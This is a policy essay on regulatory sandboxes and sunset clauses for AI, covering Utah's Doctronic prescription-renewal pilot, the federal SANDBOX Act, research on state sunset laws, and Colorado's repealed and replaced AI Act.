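The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician supported renewal in 97 percent of the cases where the system had recommended it. When the system referred a case to a physician, the physicians considered the referral appropriate in 69 percent of cases and overcautious in 31 percent.

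Out of 100 requests, the system would recommend about 72 renewals. The first physician would accept about 66 of them and question six, and about two of those six would remain in doubt after the second opinion. The system would pass on the other 28 requests, though about nine of them could have gone straight through.

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the review "very reasonable" and cited the 97 percent figure. That figure favors the system because the second physician saw only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the score. The physicians also worked for Doctronic. The 91 percent figure is the better guide, and an independent review, which the state has since commissioned, would be better still.

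Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. A doctor had approved every renewal, so this was weak evidence about how the system would perform alone. The disagreements between the system and its doctors were more informative, and Doctronic itself rated the risk in those cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

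### The medical board's objection

Doctronic's application presented the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and to shape policy, but the board found out about the agreement only once the service was live. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and interactions and decide whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

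The state refused the next day. Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to review the data. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for suspension, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

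The state's answer was reasonable for the first phase, when the added risk to patients was small, but it did not address the later phases, where the doctors' objection is strongest. Leaving the board out was also a mistake given the pilot's own aims, because a regulator that wants to learn should consult the people most likely to notice problems.

Officials did respond in other ways. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. Its director later told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had formed a joint working group. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, records the removal of one drug from the permitted list and improved requirements on health records. According to the slides, physicians agreed with the system as often as with one another. The changes to the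 pilot show regulatory learning, and they came within months.

Keeping the programme open to change may be harder. The slides mention about 40 proposals for new pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the programme had expanded to three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on. Doctronic says many patients return for further prescriptions, and it has talked to regulators in Arizona. The office can still cancel the agreement at will, but cancelling will be more difficult once thousands of patients rely on the service and hospitals have planned around it.

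### The proposed federal SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed similar waivers in the SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, an AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation that hindered its product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them. Supporters argue that agencies wrote many of these rules before modern AI existed, and that Congress could learn from the waivers which ones to amend or repeal.

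The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects to the bill. The waivers are long for an experiment. Each would last two years, but the White House office could renew it for up to ten years in total, whereas Utah's agreement with Doctronic can last two years at most. A company could build a large business in a decade, and Congress would then struggle to restore the rule even if the evidence supported doing so. If an agency didn't answer an application in time, the White House office could also presume that it had no objection, so an overworked regulator could lose a safeguard without having examined the product.

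## Sunset clauses and review clauses

A rule with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a majority to renew it, while a rule with only a review clause stays in force unless its opponents win a majority to repeal it. This matters because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Suppose one chamber of a legislature supports mandatory safety tests for AI systems by 60 votes to 40, while the other opposes them by 55 to 45. Under a review clause, officials evaluate the rule on schedule, opponents introduce a bill to repeal it, and the first chamber votes the bill down, so the tests continue. Under a sunset clause, supporters introduce a bill to renew the rule and the second chamber votes it down, so the tests end. The legislators have the same opinions and evidence in both cases. A committee chair can also cause either outcome alone by never scheduling a vote on the bill.

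### Gersen's case for temporary laws

In *Temporary Legislation*, the law professor Jacob Gersen (2007) argues that expiry dates should be the norm in policy areas where lawmakers are very uncertain. Alexander Hamilton defended an early example, the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, because it would force Congress to debate the army regularly and vote on it in public.

Gersen mainly argues that a temporary law divides one decision into stages. Legislators who have to decide again in five years will know at least as much as they did the first time, and usually more. The second vote is a good chance to correct a decision that was probably wrong, but if the decision was probably right, voting again adds work and gives opponents another chance to oppose the law. Investors in start-ups use the same reasoning when they release money in instalments and keep the option of stopping.

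Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks. People tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid or recent, and politicians often can't resist the pressure to act. A temporary law lets them respond without a long commitment, and by the time it expires the alarm may have faded. He also expects lobbyists to be more honest when they know they will face the same legislators again.

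The argument about new risks is strongest when time improves people's judgement. Gersen concedes that the public may underestimate a danger before it first causes harm. People can also become less alarmed about a rare catastrophe after a few years without one, even though those years are weak evidence of safety.

### The costs of deciding again

Each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law, but Gersen finds the overall effect on lobbying unclear because a temporary law is worth less to the industry that wants it. Suppose a favourable rule is worth *v* a year, and the industry values each year at a fraction δ of the year before. A permanent rule is then worth *v*/(1 − δ), and a rule lasting *n* years is worth *v*(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the permanent rule is worth 10*v* and a five-year rule about 4*v*. The industry should spend less on each vote but will face more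 votes. Smaller groups may be able to afford a contest over a five-year rule. But a company with a permanent lobbying office can return every five years more easily than a campaign that formed around one scandal.

An expiry date also leaves companies unsure which rules will apply to products they are designing. Gersen points out that this can distort what legislators learn. A company might have to choose between spending $10 million to meet a safety rule and paying $3 million a year in fines. If the rule is permanent, complying soon becomes cheaper. If the company expects the rule to lapse after two years, it saves $4 million by paying the fines. Legislators would then see poor compliance and few benefits, and might drop a rule that would have worked if companies had expected it to last. Temporary tax breaks and exemptions, by contrast, look more effective than permanent ones would, because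 companies rush to use them before they end. Legislators therefore learn more from temporary laws when the new evidence comes from outside research than when it comes from the behaviour of regulated companies.

Routine extension can remove the benefit of a sunset clause. In Tennessee, every new regulation expires after a year unless the legislature extends it. Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, cite research showing that legislators let only one rule lapse between 2005 and 2010. Utah's regulations also expire after a year, but according to the Cicero Institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process*, the legislature renews them in a single act that names only the exceptions. Opponents of a rule must therefore persuade legislators to single it out, much as they would have to without a sunset clause.

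Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm for Congress. Lawmakers kept a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring, but they let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992.

### What researchers have measured

Most of the evidence comes from American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and many states followed. These laws put expiry dates on many agencies or regulations at once, whereas a sunset clause applies to a single statute.

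Sobel and Dove compared the 50 states on six measures of regulation, including *Forbes* magazine's ranking, spending on enforcement, and the number of rules that agencies issued, which they had for only 28 states. States with sunset provisions had significantly less regulation per person on all six measures, even after Sobel and Dove controlled for other review procedures, income, education, unemployment and voting. When they used totals instead and controlled for population, the result was significant on three of the six. The journal version, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, also rates sunset provisions as the most effective way to reduce regulation.

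The comparison cannot establish cause and effect, because it does not follow states before and after they adopted sunset provisions. Sobel and Dove reject the idea that high levels of regulation led states to adopt these provisions, since that would have produced the opposite pattern. But legislators who dislike regulation may both adopt sunset provisions and allow fewer rules, and controlling for how a state voted in one presidential election only partly accounts for this. The Mercatus Center, which published the paper, is a free-market think tank, according to Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics*.

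Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt followed states over time in *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025). Their data run from 1963 to 2022 and separate sunsets for agencies, for rules and those led by the executive, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. They compared states that adopted sunset laws at different dates, and built artificial comparison states from weighted averages of real ones. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that GDP per person rose by about 27 percent within ten years of adoption. The estimate became much smaller when they excluded poorly matched states, and it was negative for some groups of states. Only four states had adopted sunsets for rules, so the evidence on those is thinner.

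A gain of 27 percent in ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would roughly double the usual American rate. It is hard to believe that reviewing state agencies could do that. The comparison is also difficult because almost every state eventually adopted a sunset law. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, list only Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota as never having had one. Quandt is chief economist of the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for these laws. The institute's *Regulatory Sunset* recommends an expiry date for every regulation.

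Baugus and Bose, also writing for Mercatus, examined 505 sunset reviews in eleven states. Legislatures ended 21 percent of the boards and laws under review, but Ohio accounted for most of the terminations because it reviews many small committees. Without Ohio, the figure was about 11 percent. Baugus and Bose also cite a study that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Texas, however, claims large savings, which the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) puts at $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on reviews.

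A state could have fewer rules, faster growth and lower spending without its rules fitting a new technology any better. The changes legislators make at renewal are better evidence of learning. In a sample of fifteen reviews that Baugus and Bose describe as unscientific, seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, and five to renewal without them. This suggests that a deadline can prompt useful revision, but a review clause might have prompted some of the same changes.

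### Whether expiry dates help laws pass

A sunset clause might also help governments regulate earlier, if doubtful legislators will accept a law that they can reconsider soon. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel's study of bills in the 110th Congress (2007–2009) as evidence that bills with sunset provisions are more likely to pass. The sunset clause may not be the reason, though, since sponsors may add one to bills that are already likely to pass.

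Underhill and Ayres tested the idea with 1,639 American adults. Each participant read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers randomly varied whether the law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and whether it had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

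Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but had no such effect on conservatives' support for liberal ones. The experiment took place in late 2019, when Republicans held the White House, and legislators bargaining over a real bill may behave differently from members of the public. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that an expiry date will win over opponents of an AI safety law.

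### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado replaced its AI law without needing a sunset clause. The state passed the law in May 2024, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been working on revisions ever since. The law covered AI systems that influence important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It would have required companies to manage risks, assess the systems' impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

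LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) recounts what led to the law's repeal. Businesses objected, and the governor had reservations. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 but could not agree on a revision in a special session in August 2025. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement later that month. The Colorado House Democrats say a task force convened by the governor had spent six months on a replacement. The governor signed the new law in May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own.

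Legislators thus reconsidered the law because powerful people wanted them to. The approaching start date helped by giving opponents a deadline. As with the EU's postponement, nobody had evidence of how the law's duties worked, because they had never taken effect.

Sunset reviews may be more useful for rules that few powerful people care about. Baugus and Bose cite Maryland's board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current. A review found that the profession had become too small to support its own board, and the state moved regulation of electrologists to the nursing board. An outdated rule that hampers a few small AI companies might also survive for years if nothing forces legislators to look at it.

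Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies from 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when an automated system will help make an important decision about them. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The new law drops the yearly impact assessments, which could have shown whether the systems were treating people fairly.

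These duties have no expiry date, but companies get a temporary grace period. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. Unless legislators intervene, the grace period then ends and the law becomes stricter. The same provision also ends the attorney general's duty to report on enforcement each January. The first report is due in 2028, so legislators will receive only two. The reports must give the number of lawsuits and grace periods, but they need not cover how the law affects job applicants or borrowers.

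### When a safeguard lapses

An expiry date on a safeguard can make the power problem worse. Suppose a legislature requires outside tests for AI hiring systems for five years, at a time when few employers use them. By the fifth year, the systems may have thousands of customers, and their makers may have money, allies and a good argument that new costs would disrupt hiring. The rule's supporters would then have to pass it again, when entrenchment would make that hard. Under a review clause, the rule would stay in force unless the makers won its repeal.

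In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Some members proposed making the ban permanent, but it lapsed in 2004 after lobbying by the National Rifle Association in an election year. Guns were not a new technology, but the case shows that opponents can end a safeguard by preventing a vote to renew it.

Companies do not always want a safeguard to lapse. Sobel and Dove describe the toymaker Mattel's lobbying over new testing requirements in 2008. Congress based the tests on Mattel's existing ones and exempted the company, while smaller rivals had to pay for them. Large AI developers with their own testing teams might support renewal for similar reasons, although they would probably favour a version that suited them. *After the sunset* (2013) argues that some effects of a law can also outlast it. A company that has trained staff to test its systems may keep those staff,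 but it would have less reason to if its competitors stopped testing.

Expiry dates are therefore safer on exemptions than on safeguards. When an exemption expires, the protection returns unless the companies that benefit win a renewal. They may well win one if many customers depend on the product by then, so the exemption should be short. Legislators could make a safeguard's expiry depend on evidence. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes regular cost-benefit reviews of major regulations after they take effect, starting with a pilot study. If a safeguard could lapse only after an independent review had found against it, its opponents could not end it just by delaying a vote.

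Another option is to guarantee a vote but leave the rule in force if the vote fails. Gersen describes a bill that Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1979, under which the president would have reviewed groups of agencies in turn and sent recommendations to Congress. If the committees had not acted within a year, each house would have voted on the proposals. Congress never adopted a general system of sunset review.
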